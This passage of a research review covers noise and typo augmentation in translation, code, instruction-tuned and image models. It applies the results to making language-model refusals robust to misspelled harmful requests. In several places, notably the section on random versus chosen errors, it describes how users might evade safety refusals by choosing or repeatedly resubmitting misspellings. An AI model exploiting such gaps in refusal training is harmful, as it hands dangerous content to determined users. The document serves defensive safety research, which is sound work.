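Deletion mattered most by either measure. Leaving it out shrank the improvement from 10.9 points to 2.5, close to the 1.6 points that Belinkov and Bisk got from their best synthetic mixture. The edits also worked better in combination than individually. Substitution was slightly harmful on its own, yet removing it from the mixture reduced the improvement by three points. Some of the benefit of combining edits may come from the amount of noise, since the runs with only one type of edit left 90% of words clean.

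Belinkov and Bisk's analysis of natural errors helps explain why deletion is so useful. They sorted about 40 German errors by hand and found that 34% were phonetic and 32% were missing letters. Some of the phonetic errors are also single deletions, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt". A program that deletes letters at random will sometimes produce these without any information about German pronunciation. It cannot produce "Tud" for "Tut", which replaces a letter with one that sounds the same at the end of a German word.

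Differences other than the choice of edits probably matter too. Belinkov and Bisk put noise in nearly every word and made one fixed noisy copy of the training text, while Karpukhin and colleagues kept most words clean, drew new errors on every pass, and used a newer type of network, the transformer. Nobody varied these differences one at a time. The ablation is good evidence that deletions drive the transfer, but the smaller loss on clean text may be due more to the clean words in the training data.

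### Reddit posts and real users' mistakes

TED talks with human misspellings inserted are otherwise tidy, so Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on Reddit posts with no added noise. The translation score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English, so the average did not change.

One reason is that Reddit posts contain fewer typos than their reputation suggests. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in this dataset are misspelled, which is close to the break-even points above. The posts differ from edited text mainly in slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations. A French speaker who types "catho" for "catholique" has dropped five letters on purpose, and training on one random edit per word will not prepare a model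 for that. A refusal model trained on typos would presumably have the same problem with harmful requests written in slang.

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate Reddit more closely. Their starting model, trained on speeches from the European Parliament, scored 14.42 on French Reddit posts. They then trained it further on 100,000 sentences from the same speeches with one of two kinds of noise:

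- A set of rules inserted spelling mistakes, grammatical errors, swear words and emoticons, at rates based on an analysis of the Reddit data. The score fell to 13.53.
- A pair of translation models turned each French sentence into English and back into French, with a tag asking for the style of Reddit. The score rose to 20.49.

The comparison is weaker evidence against rule-based noise than it appears. The rules added errors to the English translations the model was learning to produce, as well as to its inputs. The round-trip method also benefited from using two translation models that had trained on Reddit posts, the target domain. Vaibhav and colleagues then trained each model on about 19,000 real Reddit examples, which helped more than either kind of artificial noise and nearly eliminated the difference between the two. The model that had first trained on rule-based noise reached 25.05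 and the one that had first trained on round-trip noise reached 25.75, compared with 23.74 for the real examples alone.

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Czech. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used corrected school essays, learners' essays and web discussions to estimate how often people make each kind of error. Their program reproduces missing diacritics, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong word endings, and errors in punctuation, spacing and word order. They trained a Czech–English translation model on a mixture of clean and noisy text and tested it on 2,223 sentences that users had typed into a translation website. Human editors had corrected a second copy of each sentence, so comparing the model's results on the two copies isolates the effect of the errors.

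| BLEU | As typed | Corrected by hand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |
| Noisy training | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |

Here the errors, their frequency and their placement were all natural, and noisy training removed more than half of the gap while lowering the score on corrected text by 0.4 points. By a strict definition, this comes close to closing a gap. The result does not show that realistic noise was necessary, because Náplava and colleagues did not train a translation model on uniformly random typos for comparison. The evidence from OCR, where random noise often gave most of the benefit, suggests that such a model might have done nearly as well.

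### How much of the gap is left in large models?

These translation models learned from a limited set of sentence pairs. Large language models have already read a great deal of misspelled text, and Peters and Martins found that they cope with typos far better, even though none of the open ones they tested had any training designed for this. They swapped two neighbouring letters in a growing share of English words and measured the French translations with COMET, a learned score of translation quality. From the trend, they estimated how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error:

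| English to French | Clean score | Swap | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Adjacent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (233 million parameters) | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion) | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower (7 billion, based on Llama 2) | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text the four systems score within about a point of each other, so a developer who tested only clean text would not see how differently they handle typos. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because two multilingual systems with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters responded very differently to swapped letters, and the less robust one degraded nearly as much as OPUS. Peters and Martins could not say what caused the difference.

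Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, measured how real misspellings affect models trained on clean text. They collected about 55,000 misspellings from Wikipedia edits in six languages and fine-tuned nine models, ranging from 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, on clean text. The test data had errors in 8% to 15% of words. Averaged over languages and tasks, the models scored 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points lower on this data than on clean text. The largest mT5 model lost least, but the smallest came second among the five mT5 versions, and the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM lost more than much smaller models.

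The effect of typos depended more on the type of task than on the size of the model. Typos lowered scores by less than one point on average when the task was to recognise what a user wanted, such as playing an album. They lowered scores by 4.4 to 6.5 points when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, partly because those texts were longer and contained more errors. Refusal resembles the first task for most harmful requests, which are recognisable from their general topic. The hard cases are more like the second task because they depend on a detail, and a typo in that detail could matter much more.

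Some of these "real" errors are less natural than the label suggests. For the third task, finding names, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used a program that simulates keyboard slips. Their Wikipedia list includes only pairs of words that differ by one inserted, deleted or substituted letter, which excludes swaps such as "teh" and most phonetic spellings. The list also includes edits that replace one correct word with another, such as a French editor's change from "veux" to "veut". In a reasoning task, such an edit can change the right answer.

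Fine-tuning on clean instructions may widen the gap between a model's performance on clean prompts and on prompts with typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports that instruction tuning improved results on clean prompts but could make models more vulnerable to typos. Refusal training is a form of instruction tuning, so some of its robustness gap might come from the tuning data rather than from the base model. If so, adding typos to that data could make the gap smaller.

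### Training on noisy instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned two sizes each of the Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) base models on 122,806 instructions, damaging 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The damage took six forms: deleting common words such as "the"; shuffling, deleting, replacing or misspelling a quarter of the words; or inserting extra words. Only about one in six damaged instructions contained typos. The tests used the same six forms, so they do not measure whether the training helps with kinds of noise the models had not seen.

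The table compares training on undamaged instructions with training on only damaged ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Clean test, clean training | Clean test, noisy training | Noisy test, clean training | Noisy test, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 65.8 | 66.0 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
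| Llama 70B, MMLU | 78.1 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B, BBH | 63.0 | 66.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 70B, BBH | 81.8 | 81.7 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 72B, BBH | 83.8 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

Training on noisy instructions barely lowered scores on clean prompts, even when every instruction in the data was damaged. But it helped little on noisy prompts. The clearest gain on noisy MMLU was 1.4 points, for the larger Llama, while the two Qwen models gained 0.3 and 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The 3.2-point rise for Llama 8B on clean BBH is not reliable evidence of a benefit, because the score varied between 62.7 and 66.2 across the five training mixtures with no consistent trend.

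Part of the gap was impossible to close because some edits did not preserve the question's intent. If a program deletes "sentence" from a question about which sentence is correct, or replaces "correct" with "following", the model cannot recover the original question. Such edits make up a larger share of this experiment than typos do.

Before any fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen scored 66.7 on clean BBH prompts and 54.9 on noisy ones. Fine-tuning on clean instructions left the clean score almost unchanged at 66.8 but lowered the noisy score to 50.6. Fine-tuning with half of the instructions damaged gave scores of 67.0 and 54.8, so it avoided the drop on noisy prompts but did not make the model better at them than it was originally. For the other three models, clean fine-tuning raised the noisy BBH scores.

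Alajrami and colleagues also found that Llama 8B learned well from instructions whose words were in completely random order. They suggest that a model can often work out the task from the text that comes with the instruction, such as a paragraph to summarise. A harmful request usually has no such text, so its words are the only evidence of what the user wants. Refusal training may therefore tolerate less damage to the wording than ordinary instruction tuning does.

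They also ran ToxiGen, a safety test that prompts models about demographic groups and measures how often the output is toxic. The smaller Qwen and the smaller Llama produced less toxic text after training on only damaged instructions. The larger Llama did best with 75% of the instructions damaged, and the larger Qwen with none damaged. In a separate run on one of the three datasets, shuffling words in the instructions lowered the share of Llama 8B's outputs that were toxic from 87.4% to 84.0%.

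This is weak evidence about refusals. ToxiGen scores the content of the output and does not record whether the model declined to answer. All the ToxiGen prompts were clean, so the test does not measure how the model responds to typos. A model that writes toxic text more than 80% of the time has not learned to refuse in any useful sense, so small changes in its behaviour may not carry over to a model that has.

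### Code models and a misleading measure of robustness

The most detailed comparison of noise types is *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned code-writing models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming tasks and altered the descriptions in three ways. Character changes were typos, swapped letters and wrong capitals. Word changes used synonyms and different word endings. Sentence changes altered the tense or translated the sentence into another language and back. The scores are the share of 161 programming problems that a model solves on the first attempt, averaged over six models, two of which are the same model at different numerical precisions.

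| Training | Clean descriptions, % | Altered descriptions, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 | 19.9 |
| Clean descriptions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 4.6 |
| Altered descriptions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning on clean descriptions removed most of the gap between scores on clean and altered descriptions. The original models' trouble probably wasn't spelling, since one model's score fell from 15.3% to 3.4% when the descriptions were only rephrased. Adding noise narrowed the gap by another 1.5 points, but 1.0 of those points came from doing worse on clean descriptions and only 0.5 from solving more of the altered problems.

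The average also combines gains and losses. After noisy training, one version of CodeLlama rose from 25.4% to 29.3% on altered descriptions, while DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, fell from 45.2% to 42.4% and lost 1.5 points on clean descriptions. A model that already handles altered descriptions well may gain little from noisy training.

For the smallest model, StarCoderBase-1B, Liu and colleagues report how training on one type of change affected the others:

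| Training | Clean, % | Character changes, % | Word changes, % | Sentence changes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All types mixed | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on character changes raised scores by 1.3 points on those changes and lowered them by 2.3 to 3.4 points on everything else, which fits the definition of shifting a gap. Training on the mixture worked better than training on character changes alone, even when tested on character changes. It also matched or beat clean training on all the altered descriptions, but scored 1.1 points lower on clean ones. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so the smaller differences amount to one or two problems for a single weak model.

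Liu and colleagues mainly measure robustness by relative degradation, which is the fall in the score divided by the clean score:

relative degradation = (clean − altered) / clean

Relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses to typos, can fall even when the model gets worse. After clean training, StarCoderBase-1B solved 21.3% of problems with clean descriptions and 17.5% of problems with typos, a relative degradation of 17.8%. After training on typos, it solved 18.5% and 16.8%, a relative degradation of 9.2%. Typo training roughly halved relative degradation, but the model solved fewer problems of both kinds.

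The robustness gap for refusals has the same weakness, so the test for closing a gap also requires that the model refuse clean harmful prompts at least as often as before.

### What typos in the training data cost on clean text

Most of the losses on clean text so far have been small, and they depend on whether the corrupted input is still paired with the right answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two cases by fine-tuning GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. In some runs, 20% to 40% of the training inputs had typos in about a tenth of their words, and in others the same share of examples had wrong answers.

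Typos changed the scores by no more than about two points in either direction, apart from an unexplained 8.5-point rise for GPT-2 in one run. Wrong labels did far more harm. Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94.4% to 57.7% with 40% of the labels flipped, but was still 94.2% with typos in 40% of the inputs. A developer who adds typos to refusal data should therefore worry less about the typos themselves than about any prompts whose labels no longer match their meaning.

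The right amount of noise varies too much between studies for a general rule. Liu and colleagues got the best balance when 50% to 70% of training examples contained alterations. Náplava and colleagues found that a model for tagging grammar did best when the error rate in training was close to the rate in the test. In their collections, the error rate ranged from 4.7% of words for native English-speaking students to 22.1% for people learning Czech, so one setting is unlikely to suit both groups.

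### What decides whether the benefit carries over

The choice of edits matters, but the best one for a chatbot may differ from the best one for a 2019 translation model. The networks used by Belinkov and Bisk and by Karpukhin and colleagues process words letter by letter, with filters that detect particular letters at particular distances. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that deletions and insertions helped because these edits change those distances. A chatbot processes tokens, so a substitution can break up a word as much as a deletion can. In Peters and Martins's tests, Tower's performance fell more with an adjacent-key substitution than with a missing letter, and doubled letters barely affected it. Random deletion is still worth including because people often leave letters out, but nobody has repeated the ablation on a large language model.

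Results may not carry over from one token-based model to another. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how quickly nine models that turn sentences into vectors lose quality under noise. The share of quality that remains is roughly e^(−kε), where ε is the share of characters or words affected and k is the model's rate of decline. Deleting whole words gave a k between 1.41 and 1.57 for every model, while replacing characters gave values from 5.68 to 8.70. At those rates, the models would keep between 65% and 75% of their quality with 5% of characters replaced, and 92% or 93% with 5% of words deleted.

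Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisers, which split misspelled words in different ways. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping words. They report that training with noise improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% without hurting performance on clean text. But the disturbance depends on the tokeniser, so a typo rate that works for one model may be too low or too high for another.

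Who makes the errors also matters. Training on the same random edits recovered half of the loss from German errors but only a fifth of the loss from Czech ones. The Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers, and Belinkov and Bisk describe them as a mixture of wrong endings, confused consonants and colloquial forms, which random edits seldom produce. Czech also had the smallest training set, so the source of the errors may not be the only reason. Training a refusal model on random typos might likewise help fast, careless typists more than people writing in a second language, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

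Direct evidence on safety behaviour is scarcer. David and colleagues retrained a safety probe on text with typos, but a probe can't show whether the same training would improve a model's refusals. An experiment on refusals would need a second model trained on the same prompts without typos, to separate the effect of the typos from that of fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement in code models, and in one Qwen model it caused the gap that training with noise then closed.

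## Why does a model overfit to the noise it was trained on?

When Liu and colleagues trained a small code model on typos, it handled typos better but rewording worse. A 1995 calculation helps explain why. Training with noise makes a model less sensitive to the changes in that noise, but doesn't constrain its sensitivity to other changes. Researchers have since measured this effect more thoroughly in images than in text.

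### What the noise penalises

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives the effect of adding a little random noise to a model's inputs while training it to minimise squared error. Let x be an input, made up of numbers called features, f(x) the model's output, and y the target. The noise δ has an average of zero and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the noise on each feature, and the other entries describe how the noise on different features varies together.

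For small noise, the output is approximately

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves. Subtracting y, squaring, and averaging over the noise gives

average of (f(x + δ) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + ∇fᵀΣ∇f + (f(x) − y) · tr(HΣ)

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The term with a single δ has disappeared because the noise averages to zero. Bishop showed that the last term hardly matters either. Near the best fit, the model's errors f(x) − y average out to almost zero for each x, so their product with the curvature does too.

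Training with noise therefore adds a penalty of about ∇fᵀΣ∇f to the ordinary loss. With independent noise on two features, the penalty is

σ₁² (∂f/∂x₁)² + σ₂² (∂f/∂x₂)²

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise. If σ₂ is zero, the model can depend on the second feature as heavily as it likes without any penalty. Bishop's own noise had the same variance on every feature, so it penalised all directions equally. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) derives the version for a general Σ, in which the penalty falls mainly on the directions where the noise varies most.

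Refusal training uses a different loss, based on the logarithm of a probability, but Bishop found a similar penalty for a yes-or-no output with probability p. The penalty weights the squared gradient of the model's score, before it is converted to a probability, by p(1 − p). This weight is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so small noise has most of its effect on borderline cases.

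The calculation applies to typos only by analogy. It needs noise that can shrink towards zero, but a letter cannot be partly deleted. It also needs noise that averages to zero, but a misspelled word becomes a longer token sequence, which is not the original sequence plus a small δ. As with other noise, training on typos measures the loss only on the corrupted prompts that the program produces, so the model's behaviour on other misspellings depends on how it generalises.

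### A model with two clues

Suppose a model predicts a target y from two features, x₁ and x₂, that both equal y. In a harmful request, x₁ might represent the word that names a dangerous object and x₂ the phrasing around it, if either is enough to recognise the request as harmful. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the average of y² is 1.

On clean input, the output is (w₁ + w₂)y, so the average squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Noise with variance 1 on the first feature adds w₁² to the error, and the same noise on the second adds w₂². These results are exact because a linear model has no curvature.

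Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the clean data perfectly. The smallest such pair is (½, ½), and ordinary gradient descent reaches it when started from zero. The other rows of the table give the weights that minimise the error when the training data has noise on the first feature only, or on both.

| Training noise | Weights | Clean error | Error with noise on feature 1 | Error with noise on feature 2 |
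|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (½, ½) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feature 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | (⅓, ⅓) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A model trained with noise on feature 1 stops using that feature and relies entirely on feature 2, so its error under noise on feature 2 quadruples. A developer who tested only clean input and input with noise on feature 1 would see a perfect score on both.

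Training with noise on both features narrows the gap between noisy and clean error from 0.25 to 0.11, mostly because error on clean input rises. The error under noise on one feature falls only from 0.25 to 0.22.

Keeping half of the examples clean reduces this added error on clean input because it halves the penalty. Noise on both features now leads to weights of (0.4, 0.4), with an error of 0.04 on clean input and 0.20 under noise on either feature. If the noise is only ever on feature 1, however, the best weights are still (0, 1), so here clean examples don't make up for training on too narrow a range of noise.

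The error that noise training adds on clean input also depends on how we score the model. Suppose that y is always 1 or −1 and that only the sign of the output matters, much as a refusal depends on which side of a threshold a prompt falls. The weights (⅓, ⅓) make no mistakes on clean input. Under normally distributed noise on one feature, they get the sign wrong 2.3% of the time, exactly as often as (½, ½). The weights (0, 1) get it wrong 16% of the time when the noise is on feature 2. With this scoring, training on both noises neither reduces accuracy on clean input nor improves it on noisy input, but training on only one noise still makes the model worse on the other.

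*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) analysed linear models much more generally and reached a compatible result. Augmentation acts as a penalty whose shape depends on the covariance of the changes it makes. The resulting distortions can badly hurt a model's numerical predictions, but they are often harmless when the model only has to choose a class.

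### Two kinds of speckle

An image recognition model can learn one kind of noise and still fail on another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs and chairs, with a different distortion for each network. Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on.

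Two of the distortions were salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. People find the two similar, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance (6.25%) on the other.

Adding more types of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every distortion except a different one of these two noises. Each network could handle all eight distortions it was trained on, but got only 11% to 14% of images right when they contained the noise it had not seen. A network trained on that noise got more than 70% right.

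### When simple noise transferred

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), from the same university, reported nearly the opposite in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage to photographs at five strengths. Three of the 15 are types of noise, and the rest include blur, fog, snow and compression.

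The table's accuracies on the three noises are calculated from the published averages. The "matched" network was trained on the five noise strengths that the benchmark uses for Gaussian noise, and the "strong" network was trained on a single, higher strength.

| Further training | Clean, % | Three noises, % | Twelve other corruptions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Matched noise | 76.1 | 65 | 45.2 |
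| Strong noise | 75.9 | 59 | 47.1 |

Training on noise helped with corruptions that don't look like noise, and it made performance on clean images almost no worse. Training on strong noise closed about two-thirds of the performance gap between clean and noisy images, but only about 15% of the gap for other corruptions. Training on the same noise strengths as the test gave the best results on noise and a smaller benefit on other corruptions. OCR researchers saw a similar pattern when they copied the errors of one recogniser.

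Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far more severe noise. Rusak's network also started from a pre-trained model and continued to train on clean images, whereas Geirhos's networks were trained from scratch. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Refusal training is closer to Rusak's experiment in one respect, since it also starts from a pre-trained model.

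### Similar noise, similar results

The conflicting results make more sense if noise training helps in proportion to the similarity between the training damage and the test damage. To test this, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) devised a measure of similarity in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They applied each alteration to a set of images, recorded how much it moved a network's internal representation on average, and compared the movements. An augmentation counted as similar to a corruption if even one of the alterations it could produce came close to that corruption's average effect.

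They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, such as shifting the image or changing its colours. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the test, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on more similar alterations usually made fewer mistakes. Some similarities were easy to overlook. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, so a developer could exclude blur from the training data and still prepare the model for it.

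This raised the possibility that popular methods did well on ImageNet-C because they resembled its corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to the old ones, adjusting their strength so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the methods performed. The table shows how much each method reduced the error rate compared with ordinary training, which gave 58.1% on the old set and 57.7% on the new one.

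| Method | Reduction on old corruptions, points | Reduction on new corruptions, points |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images with altered textures) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of alterations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix (random chains of alterations, blended) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (images distorted by a network) | 17.1 | 9.4 |

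Every method helped less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest method, lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. On a smaller dataset, Patch Gaussian raised the error rate on one of the new corruptions from 42.9% to 59.5%, although it lowered the average over all ten. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate noise that would confuse the first as much as possible. That noise kept about 40% of its advantage, so their result was due partly to real transfer and partly to the choice of test corruptions.

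Mintun and colleagues tested whether the new corruptions were harder for any improved network. They found no consistent drop in five networks whose robustness came mainly from more data or different designs. But similarity is only part of the explanation. Their similarity measure did not predict errors on brightness changes, and every method helped with one of the new noises even though it was unlike the old ones by that measure.

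When they trained on a blend of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels), errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero. Adding unrelated alterations also did little harm as long as the training data included one similar to the alteration being tested. If text behaves the same way, a developer could include many kinds of misspelling at low rates instead of guessing which one matters most.

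Mintun and colleagues also suggest splitting the types of damage like a dataset, with separate types for training, tuning and testing. ImageNet-C has only 15 types, a tiny sample from which to draw conclusions about all possible damage, and most tests of typos use fewer. Kinds of misspelling that look different, such as deleted and swapped letters, may also have nearly the same effect on the model. A developer could adapt the similarity measure to language models by recording how each kind of misspelling changes the model's internal state, and then reserve the most dissimilar kinds for the final test.

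Later work uses the new corruptions as a second test. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on both sets. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) repeats the warning that a model trained on particular corruptions can overfit to them.

### Overfitting to the amount of noise

A model can also overfit to the strength of the noise. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a network on small photographs, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every image, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then measured its loss on test images with different amounts of noise. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the network did worse on clean images than on images with about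 as much noise as it was trained on.

Each of these images consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Adding independent noise to so many numbers changes an image by nearly the same total distance every time, about 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.8. The training images therefore lie in a thin shell around each original, and nothing in the training controls what the network does in the space the shell encloses.

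Adding noise to only half of the images gave much better results. Kireev and colleagues report the noise strength that worked best for each approach.

| Training | Small photographs, clean, % | Small photographs, corrupted, % | Larger photographs, clean, % | Larger photographs, corrupted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
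| Noise on half | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

Adding noise to all of the larger photographs did more harm than good, even at the weakest setting tested. Adding it to half of them raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.7 points but lowered it on clean ones by 2.8. Part of the advantage came from using stronger noise, which was possible because the other half stayed clean. On small photographs, the best strength was twice as high.

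Including clean images in training did not completely solve the problem. On the larger photographs, the half-noisy network's loss peaked at a noise strength of about 0.2, where it was roughly 1.6 times as high as at 0.45. The network had learned to handle clean images and very noisy ones, but did worse on those in between. In a comparison on the small photographs, training with Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on images with weather effects or digital damage such as compression.

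Misspelled prompts can also cluster around a typical number of errors. Karpukhin and colleagues' recipe leaves each word clean with 60% probability, so a 20-word prompt has eight misspelled words on average, and only about one copy in 1,900 has fewer than two. Training on such copies would cover heavily garbled prompts well but almost never include a prompt with a single typo, which is what most careful users would send.

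The danger may be smaller for text than for images, since Karpukhin and colleagues' translation models lost little quality on clean sentences. As a simple precaution, the program can still leave some prompts untouched and draw a different error rate for each of the others, much as Guan and Greene did for OCR errors. Varied strengths may not always work best, since Rusak and colleagues found that a single strong setting transferred better than a mix of five weaker ones. Their experiment cannot show whether the variety or the weakness caused the difference.

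### Does this still apply to models trained on the web?

The networks in these experiments learned from curated photographs, so blur and static were new to them. Large models now train on images from all over the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions were easy to find in a web-scale training set. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect earlier exposure to the same corruptions.

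Researchers designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models on them. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers overall, even though the models had probably never seen these distortions. In 2018, people had been far ahead. Broadly trained models can evidently become robust to much more than any particular noise, which the early experiments gave little reason to expect.

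Training one model on the exact distortions still raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into bent vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tiled ones, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. Li and colleagues did this only to show that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they warn against treating such training as a way to make models robust in general.

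Language models are trained on web text full of typos, so a kind of misspelling missing from the refusal data is rarely new to them. Robustness may therefore transfer better to noise held out of safety training than it did to held-out noise in Geirhos and colleagues' networks. But David and colleagues measured changes in refusals in models with the same broad training data, so exposure to typos in general text does not by itself make refusals stable.

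### Random errors and chosen errors

All of the noise so far was random, and the scores were averages. A user who wants a harmful answer can choose the misspelling. Noise augmentation minimises the average loss over corruptions,

average over c of loss(f(c(x)), y)

whereas protection against a determined user requires a low value of

maximum over c of loss(f(c(x)), y)

where c ranges over all the misspellings that preserve the request's meaning. The two can be far apart. Suppose that a model answers one in 1,000 randomly misspelled versions of a harmful request. Its refusal rate is 99.9%, but someone who submits 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if each has an independent chance of success. In the model with two clues, someone who can choose which feature to disturb will always pick the one that the training left out.

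Adversarial training targets the maximum directly. For each example, a program searches for a small change that raises the loss as much as possible, and the model trains on the changed example. It can make average results worse. Rusak and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with one trained on Gaussian noise, using tiny changes crafted to cause mistakes:

| Training | Clean, % | Crafted changes, first type, % | Crafted changes, second type, % |
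|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

The two types differ in how they limit the size of a change. Gaussian noise gave some protection against both without lowering accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training gave much more protection, particularly against the second type, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 15 points. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, which tests common kinds of image damage, from an ordinary network's 39.2% to 29.1%.

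Kireev and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on accuracy on corrupted images depends on how large a change the training allows. On small photographs, ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training gave 73.8% with the usual limit, but 82.7% with a limit one-eighth as large. The adversarially trained networks showed no sign of overfitting to one strength. On larger photographs, adversarial training added less than a percentage point, while adding Gaussian noise to half of the images added 7.7 points. That comparison favours Gaussian noise, which is one of the corruptions in the test. They mention typos as a possible use for their method, but tested only images.

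In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four designs of speech recogniser with and without augmentation that combined background noise, echoes and changes of speed. They tested each recogniser's robustness both to noisy recordings and to recordings deliberately altered to make it output a sentence of the attacker's choice.

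| Recogniser | WER in noise, before, % | WER in noise, after, % | Crafted disturbances that worked, before, % | Crafted disturbances that worked, after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.39 | 5.12 | 100 | 100 |
| Seq2seq, first version | 19.52 | 11.51 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| Seq2seq, second version | 21.08 | 14.35 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| Transformer | 19.91 | 18.85 | 100 | 100 |

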